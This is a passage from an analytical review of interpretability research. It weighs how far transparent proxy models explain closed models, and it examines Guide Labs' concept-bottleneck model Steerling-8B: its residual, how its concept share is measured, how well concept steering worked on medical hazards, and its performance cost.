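None of these API tests examines a mechanism. The two toy networks from the first section would score a perfect 1 on both answers and attributions, even though their layers divide the computation differently. Low agreement on attributions is evidence that two models compute differently, but high agreement doesn't establish that they compute the same way.

The eleven models are also ordinary ones, without architecture changes made for interpretability. A proxy with such changes may differ from the target because of them, as well as for all the reasons two ordinary models differ. Suppose a modified model tracks its ordinary version with an r² of 0.45, and the ordinary version tracks a closed target equally well. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the modified model tracks the target with an r² of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. This estimate isn't necessary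 in practice, because the same API test can compare the modified model with the target directly.

That test would be hard to run on most of the transparent models described so far. In the Qwen family, only the instruction-tuned versions clearly separated true from false questions, while the log-odds of the base versions stayed near zero at every size. Small sparse models and GPT-2 without layer normalisation have not been instruction-tuned, so they may lack the behaviour that a researcher wants to explain.

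### Stand-ins that fail on new data

A proxy can misrepresent its target even when researchers build it directly from that target. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, simplified one part of each, and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar and unfamiliar data. Researchers routinely make such simplifications, for example when they plot only the few strongest directions in a model's states.

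In the first task, a two-layer model had to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The first layer worked out the nesting depth at each position. The second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They kept only the strongest few directions in the queries and keys.
- They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
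- They put all the attention on the token with the highest score.

With only four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, it often gave different answers, while the original remained almost perfect. Clustering caused a similar loss. The third simplification still closely matched the original on new structures but not on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. A stand-in can therefore make the model it represents look less or more capable than it is.

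Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps coarse features and loses fine ones. Their models' states clearly encoded whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is enough to distinguish an open bracket at depth 1 from one at depth 2, but not from one at depth 3.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. The team trained four-layer models on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models matched the originals less well in the new languages, especially when closing brackets and repeating earlier names. Simplifying one attention head that behaved like an induction head had a particularly large effect. When the team reduced its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified and original models agreed on 75% of repeated names in Java, and on as few as 61% in another language. More deeply nested Java caused no extra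 disagreement, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

These are small models, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow some of the gaps. But the team simplified only one component at a time, while a transparent proxy differs from its target throughout. GPT-2 XL without layer normalisation had a similar weakness, failing on rare combinations of line breaks and tabs. People most want to know what a frontier model will do in unusual situations, and a proxy's agreement with it on ordinary text is little evidence of that.

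### What a proxy can establish

A proxy can be useful without closely matching its target, because a researcher can use it to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis on the target, and a wrong hypothesis does little harm. For example, Gao and colleagues used their sparse model's bracket circuit to predict mistakes, and an outsider with only API access could look for the same mistakes in a closed model.

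Proxies are also good for testing methods, because researchers can choose or build models in which they know the right answer, as Sun and Toneva did for their comparison score. Some patterns also recur across architectures. For example, induction heads appear in ordinary, looped and sparsely connected models.

The argument against using a proxy is that it resembles the target model least where the resemblance would be most useful. Models share correct answers more than they share the causes of their mistakes, and they respond differently to new instructions. A proxy can also lack something that the target has. For example, GPT-2's confidence neurons stop working when its normalisation is removed.

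How much a proxy can establish therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the proxy contributes | What remains to be checked on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer can solve this task in this way | One clear example is enough | Nothing |
| This interpretability method can give wrong answers | A failure in a model whose mechanism is known | Nothing, although a success in the proxy may not carry over |
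| The target's answer depends on this sentence | A good guess, if one sentence strongly supports the proxy's answer | Delete the sentence and measure the change |
| The target uses this circuit | A hypothesis, and the mistakes it predicts | Provoke the mistakes through the API, then ablate the circuit if the weights are available |
| The target has no mechanism for some dangerous behaviour | Very little | Search the target itself |

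An outsider can make real progress on the third claim and some on the fourth. If the closed model doesn't make the mistakes that a proposed circuit predicts, the outsider can rule that circuit out. But several circuits may predict the same mistakes, so only someone with the weights can confirm one. Work on a proxy cannot support the last claim.

### Deploying the transparent model itself

People could avoid the transfer problem by using the transparent model for the job itself. An explanation would then concern the model that produced the answer, so it wouldn't matter whether any other model works the same way. Sparse transformers are still far too expensive for this, but Guide Labs has built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, for the purpose.

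Steerling-8B is based on the concept bottleneck, a design in which a network scores concepts that people can name and then makes its prediction from those scores. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. A transformer fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. After its last layer, a concept module splits the final state h into three parts:

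h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts, from subjects such as politics to styles such as sarcasm. The second, û, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual, ε, is what remains. The output layer is linear, so each concept adds a definite amount to each token's logit. If a concept has a weight of 0.9 and its vector alone would add 2 to the logit of "heart", it contributes 1.8.

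The team built an automatic system that labels each passage of the training text with the concepts that appear in it. One added loss trains the labelled part to detect those concepts, and others train the unlabelled part to capture what is left without duplicating the labelled part.

### Does everything pass through the concepts?

The original plan, which Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, was for a module with no residual, in which "every prediction must go through concepts". They reported that models with and without the module performed almost equally well. But Steerling-8B has a residual, and Madsen and colleagues explain that they kept it because removing it reduced capability too much in a smaller trial.

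Because the residual is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, the equation above reduces to h̄ = h. According to the printed equations, then, the output layer in normal use receives exactly the state it would have received without the concept module. The concepts describe that final state, but any state can be described this way, well or badly. The description has value because the training code sometimes randomly dropped the residual and sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, so the backbone couldn't rely on the residual always being there.

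How much still goes through the residual? Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, credits the concept module with over 84% of the contribution to each token, and Madsen and colleagues give 87.6%. They calculate this share from absolute values:

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The concepts' share counts contributions in full even when they cancel. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the net effect comes entirely from the residual. The share also includes the unlabelled concepts, which someone still has to interpret. In a more convincing test, Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model and found only small effects on several benchmarks.

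Even if the residual were zero, most of the computation would remain unexplained, because the concept module has about 4% of the parameters and acts only after the transformer has finished. The module can show that a medical concept raised the logit of a word, but not how the transformer layers computed that the concept applied. Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". They also warn that a concept can carry more than its label suggests, as when a "sports" concept also encodes gender.

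The concept loss also trains the backbone, so it may change how the backbone's layers compute. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of the same design with and without the module. Ablating the attention heads in both versions would show whether the module changes the backbone's mechanism.

### Can people correct the model through its concepts?

Guide Labs presents control as a main benefit of the design: a user can turn down a concept that causes a bad output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the hazards. The team then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard, using the 132 hazards that physicians wrote for the study.

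| Concepts changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 linked to the hazard, set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. That is a poor result for the model, but it may not mean that the changes did harm. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers by random sampling, and they mention switching to deterministic output only for experiments on another model. The model originally detected 36% of these cases. If each answer were an independent draw at that rate, rerunning the unchanged model would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. Those numbers are close to the results for random concepts, so sampling could account for much of what the team observed. Rerunning the unchanged model with a different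 seed would show whether it does.

The concepts may also have been a poor fit. Basu and colleagues describe the library as medical, but Madsen and colleagues describe a general one that they built from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. The steering methods also differ. Basu and colleagues overwrote the scores in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues add a concept's vector to the transformer's state at many layers before the module. Researchers steer ordinary models in much the same way, but here the vector is one the model learned in training. Madsen and colleagues also found that they couldn't reliably steer a late pretraining checkpoint, which they attributed to the absence of steering during training.

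An ordinary model in the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B, responded better. Adding one direction to its states corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. That experiment used deterministic output, so the comparison with Steerling-8B isn't even, but it doesn't suggest that a built-in concept layer made errors easier to fix. Qwen's readable knowledge didn't help much either. A linear probe could tell hazards from harmless messages almost perfectly, yet 60 of the 79 misses remained.

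### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate any performance loss caused by the concept module.

The team's matched smaller models do isolate the module's effect, and the team concludes from them that the module imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. The fitted curves are too uncertain to establish that. For ordinary next-token models, the fit puts the lowest achievable loss at 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it (90% interval about 0.5 to 1.6). Taken literally, the fit implies that a large enough model would predict text far better with the module than without it. More likely, the module handicapped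 the smallest models, where it made up as much as 89% of the parameters, and so made the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 that the team's best fit predicted.

For most users, the module would account for the smaller part of the performance lost by switching. The models that Guide Labs reported beating on average at release, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, both date from 2023. A hospital or a bank might accept that level of performance for a narrow task in exchange for a record of which concepts influenced each output. Someone who needs a current frontier model's abilities would lose far more than 10% by switching, and nobody has yet trained a concept bottleneck at that scale.
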